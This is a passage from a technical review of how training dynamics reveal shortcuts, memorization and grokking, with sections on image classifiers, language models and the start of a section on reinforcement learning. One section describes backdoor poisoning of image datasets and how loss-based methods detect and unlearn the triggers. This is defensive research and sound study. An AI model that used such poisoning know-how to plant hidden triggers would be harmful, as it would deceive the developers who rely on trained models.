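Several methods try to correct for a shortcut without knowing what it is. The best known, Just Train Twice, trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong early in training. This works only if, at some point in training, the first network has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this assumption had lacked a theoretical justification, and their XOR theorem describes a case where it holds.

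In the parity task, the network's predictions closely matched the shortcut before it learned the core feature, so its early errors were mostly on examples where the shortcut fails. Qiu and colleagues found the same on several popular benchmarks, where the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature. They then used staircase functions, which are built from the terms x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so that learning each term helps with the next. On these functions, the network learned the core feature and the shortcut at the same time. They argue that staircases resemble real data more closely than parities do, because features in real data also build on each other.

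The Jaccard score measures how well a method finds the exceptions. It is the number of exceptions the method caught divided by the number of examples that were either exceptions or selected by the method. If a dataset has 500 exceptions and the first network makes 1,000 errors, including 400 of the exceptions, the score is 400/1,100, or 0.36. On a difficult staircase task, Just Train Twice and SPARE, which also tries to find the exceptions early in training, both scored below 0.5 no matter when the first network stopped training.

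The same happened with a harder set of paired pictures. The core task was to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut was whether the other picture showed a truck or a car, which agreed with the label 95% of the time. Even after the second run, accuracy on the worst group was only 0.53 on this task and 0.42 on the staircase task. Scores were also poor on the real datasets tested.

All four debiasing methods that Qiu and colleagues tried on the harder paired pictures did worse than ordinary training. The score was the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones on balanced test data, so 0 is chance. Ordinary training scored 0.375, training on balanced data scored 0.70, and the debiasing methods scored between −0.22 and 0.15. When the first network's errors include both exceptions to the shortcut and images that are merely difficult, giving them more weight does not reliably teach the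 core feature. Developers also have to decide when to stop training the first network, and researchers usually choose by testing on validation data with known shortcuts.

### Backdoors and fast-falling loss

Other methods look for the images that carry the shortcut, on the assumption that the network learns them unusually fast. Backdoor attacks are a convenient test because the researchers know which images they have poisoned. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks. For every attack, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. The fall was faster for stronger attacks, and for six of the nine the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

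Detection is harder than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues trained networks on data poisoned with a simple attack called BadNets. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, 26% were poisoned on CIFAR-10, 89% on a set of traffic signs and 21% on a subset of ImageNet. A random selection would have contained 10%. By epoch 20, the network had also learned many clean images well, and some poisoned images still had a high loss.

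They improved detection by changing the training objective for the first 20 epochs. If ℓ is the loss on an image, the network instead minimizes

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$$

with γ = 0.5. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Most clean images stay near the threshold, but the trigger is so easy to learn that the loss on poisoned images drops below it anyway. All of the 1% with the lowest loss were then poisoned, on all three datasets. Li and colleagues later raised the loss on those images deliberately, which made the network unlearn the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

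*BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, confirms that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, especially when the attack is strong. But in some BadNets runs, a developer who relied on the training loss would have missed an attack that worked very well on test images, because the loss was no lower on the poisoned training images than on the clean ones.

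Natural shortcuts, such as traces of a hospital's X-ray equipment, are probably harder to find than backdoors because they aren't designed to be easy to recognize. Li and colleagues found that their method was less effective against an attack that blends the trigger into the whole image. They suspect this is because the blended trigger resembles natural patterns in clean images.

### A deliberately weak network

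Early training helps reveal shortcuts because the network can't yet do much. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) got a similar effect in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* by using a very simple network, which stays limited even after training. They reason that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so if the simple network does nearly as well as a strong one, the data may contain a shortcut.

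On the digits, their weak model was a single layer with no hidden neurons, and the strong one was a ResNet-56. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, both networks were convolutional, and the planted shortcut was a distinctive texture for each class. The table gives accuracy on test images of the same kind as the training images:

| Dataset | Weak network | Strong network | Difference |
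|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 90.8% | 99.6% | 8.8 points |
| Coloured digits | 97.0% | 99.9% | 2.9 points |
| Plain photographs | 8.5% | 41.4% | 32.9 points |
| Photographs with a texture for each class | 70.1% | 88.0% | 17.9 points |

The shortcut narrowed the gap in both cases. Despite its extra capacity, the strong network also depended on colour more than the weak one did. After training on coloured digits, it scored 38.4% on plain digits, compared with 61.7% for the weak network.

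Dagaev and colleagues also used the weak network to find individual images with the shortcut. For each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, they added a short coloured line to 30% of the images. Each image's weight was one minus the probability that the weak network gave to the correct label, so images with a high probability had weights near zero. A simple classifier using these weights detected whether an image had the line with 91.5% accuracy. With weights from a strong network, accuracy was 70.0%, the same as guessing that no image had the line. The strong network had learned to classify nearly all the images, so its final confidence gave no information about the shortcut.

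When Dagaev and colleagues trained a strong network using example weights from the weak network, the strong network relied much less on the line. The benefit was smaller for easy pairs of classes, such as frogs and ships, probably because the weak network had also learned some legitimate differences between them. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that developers have no simple way to determine how weak the weak network should be.

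### A scanner shortcut nobody planted

In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect pneumothorax on X-rays from two scanners in a large hospital dataset. For each test image, they recorded the probability of the correct label at every epoch, then plotted the mean against the standard deviation to make a data map.

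In the training set, 270 of about 43,000 images from one scanner showed a pneumothorax, but only 36 of about 43,000 from the other did. A network could therefore learn that the second scanner suggests a healthy patient. The test set had three positive cases from that scanner, and all three stood out on the data map because the network gave the correct label such a low probability. When the researchers trained only on images from the first scanner, the network gave the correct label a higher probability in these three cases, even though it had never trained on images from the second scanner.

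This is a natural shortcut that shows up in the training dynamics, but three positive cases are little evidence. The thousands of test images of healthy patients also separated by scanner, which is better evidence. The researchers could see the pattern because they knew which scanner had taken each image, and a radiology resident had told them that scanners were the main source of variation. Without that information, the three cases would have looked like difficult or mislabelled images.

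Sourget and colleagues also tested whether diversity metrics, which score how varied a dataset is, could predict what happens in training, and found no clear pattern. The metric that came closest to doing so compares the training images with a reference set. It gave a mixture of plain and fractured digits a higher score than a mixture of plain and swollen ones. The data maps did not match this ranking, because adding swollen digits helped the network learn every type of digit. A high diversity score therefore cannot replace monitoring the training run. Adding images from another scanner had itself introduced the shortcut.

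### False alarms

All of these detectors respond to features that are easy to learn, and many easy features are legitimate. Plain MNIST digits have a mean prediction depth of 2.2, which is much closer to the patched Japanese characters at 1.1 than to the unpatched ones at 5.0. In the paired pictures, digits were the shortcut in two versions and the core feature in two others, and we would expect a network that relies on digits to have similar depths in both cases.

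Murali and colleagues found the same order of difficulty when they replaced prediction depth with the uncertainty of a group of linear models. The patched characters were again the easiest, followed by plain digits, clothing, unpatched characters and photographs. This suggests that a dataset's prediction depth mostly reflects how easy the dataset is, with or without a shortcut.

The gap between weak and strong networks has the same problem, because no single threshold classifies all four datasets correctly. Flagging any gap below 5 points would catch the coloured digits and correctly pass the plain ones, but it would miss the photographs with textures. A threshold of 20 points would catch both shortcuts but wrongly flag the plain digits.

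For individual images, the low-loss test of Li and colleagues has the clearest numbers. Without the change to the training objective, 74% of the images it selected from CIFAR-10 were clean, as were 11% of those from the traffic-sign dataset and 79% of those from ImageNet. With the change, there were no false alarms on the poisoned datasets. But the method always selects 1% of the images, so every selection from a dataset with no poison is a false alarm, and the method doesn't help a developer decide whether there was an attack. Running the full procedure on clean data lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points, a small loss for protection against an attack.

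None of these studies ran a detector on a large collection of clean datasets, some easy and some hard, so it is unknown how often an alarm would be false in practice. The warning is most informative when the developer has good reason to think the task is hard, as with the X-rays. An early peak in a classifier for handwritten digits would be very weak evidence of a shortcut, because that task is easy.

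## Language models trained on fixed text

Most studies of training dynamics in language models compare memorization with generalization, and only a few examine shortcuts. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The training text is fixed because the model's outputs don't change it, unlike in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become the training data.

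### Grokking in small networks

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 50 = 37. A network can memorize the answer to each training pair, or it can learn to add, which also works for new pairs. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers often reach perfect training accuracy on such tasks long before their accuracy on new cases rises. Researchers call this delayed rise grokking.

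In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to almost 100%.

They then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and scores every candidate answer c by a sum of terms of the form

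$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. A single frequency k is not enough, because the closest wrong answer scores about 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies, whose terms all peak together only at the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure the two solutions separately. For the restricted loss, they kept only the waves at these frequencies in the network's output, which shows how well the adding mechanism works alone. For the excluded loss, they removed only these waves and tested on the training pairs, which shows how well the network does without the mechanism.

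| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | training loss falls, test loss stays high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | both flat | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | test loss drops suddenly | keeps falling | level |

In the first period, the network memorizes. In the second, it gradually builds the adding mechanism and comes to depend on it, though neither ordinary loss curve changes. In the third, it discards what it memorized. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours the solution that needs smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. With enough training data, the two losses fell together.

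These measures explain the jump, but a developer could not have used them to anticipate it, because the five frequencies they depend on come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

### What a flat loss leaves open

The training loss depends only on the probabilities the network gives to the correct answers in the training pairs, and it can be well above zero even when every answer is right. With 31 possible answers, a network might always give 4% to the right answer and 3.2% to each of the other 30. Its top answer is then always right, but its loss is 3.22, only slightly lower than the 3.43 it would get by guessing. Two networks with this loss can have completely different internal features and perform very differently on new pairs.

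In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) showed that a network can change substantially while its training loss stays nearly flat. They trained a network with one hidden layer to add pairs of numbers from a set of 31, repeated the training 20 times from different starting points, and chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During this period, every run kept perfect training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%. In a one-block transformer, the training loss rose as accuracy on new pairs approached 100%.

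They also periodically fitted a separate output layer to the network's hidden features, using only the training pairs. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The features were therefore good enough to generalize from before the network's own output layer could make full use of them.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual update rule that, apart from weight decay, moves the weights by the same distance however small the gradient is. The weights therefore keep moving when the loss is flat, so ordinary training may show the effect less clearly. They measured the features directly as the share of hidden activity that depends only on the sum a + b. This share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. They had to know that the sum was the core feature to choose this measure.

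### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, goes through an enormous collection of text about once. Grokking experiments repeat a tiny dataset thousands of times, so it was unclear whether anything similar would happen in pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 training passages from each of four domains and tested the checkpoints on benchmarks after brief fine-tuning.

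Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorized from the step when its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They sorted the passages by this step and paired each group with benchmark questions on similar subjects. Benchmark accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages whose loss levelled off later. They call this local grokking because the timing differs between groups.

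This is weaker evidence than the modular addition results. Li and colleagues sorted the benchmark questions by the step from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy had to rise around its own step. The delay is meaningful only because of the pairing with training passages. Their criterion for memorization is also loose, since a model can predict an ordinary passage well without having read it, and they note that the loss on some data may settle before training reaches it. A passage the model predicts well without having read it is not memorized under Feldman's definition.

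Li and colleagues also propose two measures that do not require a test set. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (experts) and sends each token to only a few of them. The pathway distance counts the changes needed to turn one passage's list of experts into another's. If one passage mainly uses experts 3, 1 and 7 in three successive layers and another uses 3, 4 and 7, the distance is 1. Pathway consistency measures how similar a passage's choices of experts are from one layer to the next. After the loss on a group had settled, distances fell and consistency rose. The table shows how these measures and the ordinary losses correlated with benchmark accuracy:

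| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The correlations are impressive, but they come from one training run and only from checkpoints after accuracy began to rise steadily. That leaves fewer than ten points per domain, and any quantity that steadily rises or falls over the same period would correlate strongly with accuracy. A low distance is also ambiguous, because nearly all passages follow the same path at the start of training. A better test would compare several runs, including some that generalize badly.

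### Accuracy before memorization

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for fine-tuning in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* They trained models on math problems with written solutions, where each problem has one correct answer but many valid ways to reach it. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A model that reaches 72 in different words from the training solution has probably solved the problem, while one that reproduces that solution word for word may just have memorized it.

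To measure how closely a model follows the training solution y to problem x, they use its perplexity:

$$\operatorname{Perp}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\log f(y\mid x)\Big)$$

where n is the number of tokens in the solution and f is the probability the model gives to the whole of it. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain of every token. The solution counts as memorized when the perplexity is no higher than a threshold p. Pre-memorization accuracy after m epochs is then

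$$\min\Big\{\max_{m'\le m}\operatorname{Acc}_{m'}\cdot\mathbb 1[\operatorname{Perp}_{m'}>p],\ \operatorname{Acc}_m\Big\}$$

Here Acc is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, and the bracketed term is 1 before memorization and 0 after it. In words, it is the best accuracy the model reached on the problem before memorizing the solution, unless its current accuracy is lower. Suppose p is 1.5 and two problems have these records:

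| Epoch | Problem A, accuracy | Problem A, perplexity | Problem B, accuracy | Problem B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The model ends with perfect accuracy on both problems, but its pre-memorization accuracy is 70% on A and 10% on B. If these were the only training problems, the predicted test accuracy would be 40%.

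Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on GSM8K (school math problems) and MATH (harder ones), varying the learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data. Average pre-memorization accuracy accounted for 94% of the variation in Llama's test accuracy on GSM8K and 95% on MATH. For Gemma, the figures were 97% and 88%. The researchers also compared predictors of the gap between training and test accuracy for Llama on GSM8K. Their measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap, compared with −0.72 for the variance of parameter gradients between batches, 0.59 for the distance the weights had moved, and −0.04 for an estimate based on the model's confidence.

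Pre-memorization accuracy also helps identify individual problems on which the model is fragile. When the researchers made the model start its answer with "First" or "We know that", accuracy dropped much more on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy, apparently because the model had learned those solutions as fixed strings. Adding rephrased versions of these problems to the training set took half to two thirds as much data as random additions to achieve the same improvement in test accuracy.

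This is the strongest quantitative link between training dynamics and generalization in language models, but it requires some test data. Kang and colleagues tried many values of the threshold p and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy. One to three runs with known test results were enough to find a value that also worked for other runs with the same model and dataset.

Pre-memorization accuracy would fail to detect a shortcut for a different reason. If a model finds the right answer from a cue that also appears in the test problems, its pre-memorization accuracy and test accuracy will both be high.

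### Memorizing wrong answers

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small transformer solved addition problems before it memorized wrong answers to them. The model was trained on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000 it predicted the correct first digit for almost all the mislabeled sums, even though their correct answers never appeared in the training data. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Similarly, Fazla and Hashemi's theorem predicts that a network will at first get the exceptions to an easy rule wrong.

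The finished model still did the addition. When Du and colleagues read a prediction from the second layer, it matched the correct sum for about 50% of the mislabelled examples and the memorized answer for about 10%. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

In another task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" To answer correctly, it first has to identify the mentor. A lookup table could supply the memorized wrong answers without this step, but removing the mentor's identity from the hidden layers also made the model worse at recalling them. The model's memorization relied on its reasoning, so detecting the correct computation inside a network does not show that the output follows from it.

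### When memorization forms in pretraining

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies word-for-word memorization in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and training data. A sequence counts as memorized if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. The researchers call a memorized sequence recited if it occurs more than five times in the training data and recollected otherwise. They compared 32 sequences of each type with two equally large control groups of sequences that the model had not memorized.

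In the model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on recited sequences separated from the controls by step 256 and the loss on recollected sequences by step 1,000, both less than 1% of the way through training. Eichin and colleagues divide the process into three phases. Most of the memorization forms by about step 5,000, their measurements settle between roughly steps 5,000 and 20,000, and after that the model mostly maintains what it has memorized. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences, nearly twice the share for the controls. Its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, reached its first plateau at about the same time.

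To explain why some sequences survive, they calculated how each part of a training update changes the loss on a given sequence x:

$$I(x)=-\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi(x),u)$$

Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the update, and u is the part of the update that comes from a given source, such as one training example. The update is subtracted from the weights. The three factors are how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, how large u is, and how closely the directions of Φ and u agree. A negative result means the loss on x falls.

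When the update came from the sequence itself, the directions agreed best for recited sequences, with a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.25 for recollected sequences and 0.18 for the controls. But updates from other training data worked against the recited sequences from step 256 on, while their average effect on recollected sequences was close to zero. Training therefore keeps undoing what the model has learned about recited sequences, so it needs to see them often. In Maini and colleagues' work on images, too, whether an example was forgotten depended on how strongly the other examples contradicted it.

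A simple classifier could identify the sequences that the finished model would reproduce. At step 10,000, it was right 84.4% of the time using only the loss and 90.6% of the time with the three factors added, compared with 50% for guessing. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, its accuracy was 77.3% using only the loss and 88.3% with the factors added. The loss is less informative in larger models because they also predict ordinary text well.

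These results come from 128 sequences per model, and the classifier learned from examples whose outcome was already known. The researchers also had to simulate the updates, because the Pythia developers had not saved the optimizer's internal state. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences that earlier work had listed as memorized did not reproduce exactly on the researchers' hardware, so whether a sequence passes the 32-token test can depend on tiny numerical differences.

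### How much can grammar explain?

A model may reproduce a training sentence because the sentence is predictable, not because the model remembers it. In natural language, it is hard to tell how well a model could predict sentences from knowledge of the language alone. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, constructed a language for which they could calculate this.

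The language has 60 words in six classes of ten, A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence contains one word from each of A to E, in that order, plus a U word at the beginning or the end. A model that knows nothing gives every word the same probability, so a six-word sentence costs it

$$6\log_2 60\approx 35.44\ \text{bits}$$

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training set, has ten choices for each word and two positions for the U word:

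$$1+6\log_2 10\approx 20.93\ \text{bits}$$

The difference is 14.51 bits. If the score is the number of bits needed to encode a sentence minus 35.44, then learning the grammar alone can lower the average score to −14.51 at best. A lower average on the training sentences must come from memorizing them.

The training set contained half of the possible combinations of A to E. Memorizing exactly which half would save a model only one more bit, so the average score on training sentences cannot fall below −15.51. The score on new sentences can rise without limit as the model assigns them probabilities closer to zero. The gap between the two scores is therefore a more sensitive sign of memorization than the training score alone.

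Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers for a million steps. At first, the scores for training sentences and new sentences fell together towards −14.51 in all three models. The smallest model stayed near that level. In the larger two, the scores for training sentences later fell below it and new sentences became less probable again, most strongly in the largest model. By the end, the largest model gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than almost any new one. This measure separates memorization from generalization more cleanly than any other here, but only because the researchers had written the grammar themselves.

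### In sequence or in parallel?

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against Morris and colleagues, who had proposed that language models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. The other studies disagree about the order as well:

| Study | What counts as memorization | What counts as generalization | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | fitting training pairs without the adding mechanism | right answers to new pairs | memorization first |
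| Li and colleagues | low, settled loss on a passage | benchmark accuracy | memorization first |
| Eichin and colleagues | exact continuation of a sequence | a grammar test | roughly together |
| Kang and colleagues | high probability for the training solution | right answers before that point | generalization first, to varying degrees |
| Du and colleagues | giving the wrong label | the correct answer to the same problem | generalization first |
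| Wang and colleagues | a score below the grammar baseline | a good score on new sentences | generalization first |

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Li and colleagues' criterion, if applied to the artificial language, would count a sentence as memorized once its score settled near −14.51, even if the model did equally well on new sentences. Wang and colleagues would call the same behaviour generalization. Eichin and colleagues compare exact recall of some sequences with grammar in general, and a model could plausibly learn both at once.

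The results of Nanda and colleagues and Du and colleagues do conflict, since both groups trained small transformers to add and defined their terms clearly. A likely explanation is that the rule was harder to learn from Nanda and colleagues' data. They had only about 3,800 training pairs, so the network could store the answers before it learned the rule, and the delay in learning the rule disappeared when they provided enough data. Du and colleagues provided 40,000 sums, 95% of them correct, and their network was applying the rule before it had stored the incorrect ones. They mention grokking as an exception to the order they found. Kang and colleagues' models already knew a lot of mathematics before fine-tuning, which would also favour generalization.

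The order in which a model memorizes examples and learns a rule therefore depends on which solution is easier to reach, as with shortcuts and core features. A developer cannot tell from an early fit to the data alone whether the model has memorized the examples or learned a rule.

### Switching between patterns and rules

These accounts all describe a model that moves from one kind of solution to another and stays there, at least for a while. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that large models can instead switch back and forth. They tested in-context learning (inferring a task from a few examples in the prompt) with prompts where a superficial pattern and the real task lead to different answers.

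One prompt contains three solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4 instead of calculating the correct answer, 8. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and standard benchmark scores looked stable.

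Other tests gave similar results. In one, the prompt included examples in which favourable film reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Some checkpoints followed the reversed rule, while others used the labels' usual meanings. In another test, the prompt gave scattered facts about a historical person without naming them. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, OLMo3-32B could name one such person about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about that person's life varied between 20% and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints.

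Wen and colleagues checked several simple explanations for the switching. General noise would also affect ordinary tasks, but accuracy was steady on ten common datasets. The switching also appeared in the model's probabilities, so it did not depend on scoring answers as strictly right or wrong. One more training step hardly changed the model's behaviour, even with a large step size, so the switches were not jitter from one update to the next. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers suggest that circuits for shallow patterns and circuits for general rules compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which ones prevail.

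The sequence 1, 2, 3 is a minor example of a shortcut because it matches every answer in the prompt but fails on the next problem. These results are therefore more relevant to shortcuts than most work on memorization, and they suggest that shortcuts are hard to detect from the loss curve. A developer who examined OLMo3-32B at 2.17 trillion tokens would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who examined it slightly later.

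The tests can still be useful for choosing checkpoints. After the same mathematical training, a checkpoint that had done well on them scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 29.8% for one that had done badly. But the same checkpoint often followed the superficial pattern on one dataset and the rule on another. Larger models were more consistent across datasets. A developer also has to design a prompt for each pattern, so the tests can detect only patterns that someone has thought of.

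### Loss curvature in language models

Garg and colleagues' measure of curvature is high for images that a network has memorized. For language models, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured curvature with respect to the weights instead of the input, and averaged it over many passages. Averaging reverses the pattern, because directions in the space of weights that matter for only one memorized passage look flat. Suppose each of 1,000 memorized passages has a curvature of 100 along its own direction, and every passage has a curvature of 2 along one shared direction. The average curvature is then only 0.1 along each passage's own direction, but still 2 along the shared one.

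Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the researchers approximate it for each weight matrix from two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Each pair of eigenvectors from the two matrices gives one component of the weights, and the product of the two eigenvalues gives its curvature:

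$$\Pi_{ij}=\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they edited parts of three layers in this way. The table gives accuracy as a share of the unedited model's:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reproducing memorized training passages | 3% |
| Reproducing memorized historical quotations | 16% |
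| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit damages some abilities more than others. In one school problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original up to the last line, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic and rare facts seem to depend on narrow components similar to those used for exact recall. Accuracy on questions about who runs a given company fell by 78%, while accuracy on well-known facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

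The method finds memorized material without a list of what to remove, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit. A competing method that does need a list reduced recall of the listed kind of text to 6%, but recall of the quotations only to 60%. Deleting components by their size instead of their curvature worked almost as well on text, with 3.0% recall of training passages and 17.5% of quotations, which weakens the case that curvature specifically matters. Both edits also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

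A widely shared shortcut would probably survive the edit, because the method keeps the components that many examples use.

A network that generalizes can even have higher total curvature than one that doesn't. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization? (2026)* compares two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. With weight decay, all five runs grokked, and the largest curvature was about 59,000. Without regularization, no run grokked, and the largest curvature was about 7. With sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat solutions, it was below 0.5, and no run grokked. The order was the same after correcting for the size of the weights. One plausible reason is that a network that is extremely confident about its training pairs has almost no curvature there, whether or not it has learned to add. Merullo and colleagues compare directions within one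 model, so their result can still hold, but a flat solution is not good evidence that a model generalizes.

### Shortcuts in language-understanding datasets

The best-known shortcuts in text come from the people who write the examples. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentences for SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and an easy way to contradict a description of a boy in a pool is to write that nobody is in a pool. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling (2025)* reports that every SNLI example containing "nobody is" has the label "contradiction", so a model can classify all of them correctly without using the first sentence.

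*Dataset Cartography (2020)* introduced the kind of data map that Sourget and colleagues later drew for X-rays. One coordinate, confidence, is the mean probability of the correct label across epochs, and the other, variability, is its standard deviation. Three invented examples show how the regions of the map differ:

| Probability of the correct label over five epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
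|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.07 | easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | hard to learn |

Most SNLI examples were easy to learn for RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. Many of the hard ones had wrong labels. Forgetting and consistency scores often point to labelling errors in images too.

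Examples with an annotation shortcut should fall in the easy region, just as a red 3 is easy when all the other 3s are red, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *WANLI (2022)*, which describes a dataset built using data maps, cites Gardner and colleagues for the finding that ambiguous examples contain fewer spurious correlations. It also cites Tu and colleagues, who found that examples that contradict a shortcut take more epochs to learn, which could explain why they look ambiguous early on. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models? (2023)* uses data maps only for hints about shortcuts, such as the word "not" as a cue for contradiction, and leaves the diagnosis to a person who inspects the examples.

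A direct test would mark every example that contains a known cue and compare how many fall in each region with the counts for similar examples without the cue. Even if the examples with the cue were clearly concentrated in the easy region, an example's presence there would not show that the model had used a shortcut. "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts the description of the boy, so a model that understands both sentences should also find the example easy.

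Discarding the easy examples does not fix the problem either. *Generalization in NLI (2021)* tested models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat simple rules, such as assuming that one sentence implies another because they share words. Training only on ambiguous and hard examples did not improve performance. The models needed easy examples at the start of training, so the researchers trained them first on the easiest 25% and then only on the hard ones.

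## What these measurements mean in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own attempts, so the training text changes as the model does, even if the prompts stay the same. Statistics such as forgetting counts therefore need new definitions, and some no longer mean the same thing.

### One step of training

Suppose the prompt is a programming problem, and the grader (also called the verifier) runs the model's code against tests. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps.

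1. Sample a group of rollouts, for instance eight attempts at the same problem.
2. Score each rollout. Here the reward is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails.
3. Compare each reward r with the group's mean μ and divide by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

4. Adjust the parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage has a larger effect.

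If p is the share of successes in the group, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)), as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves. For eight rollouts, this gives:

| Successes | Variance of the rewards | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
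| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

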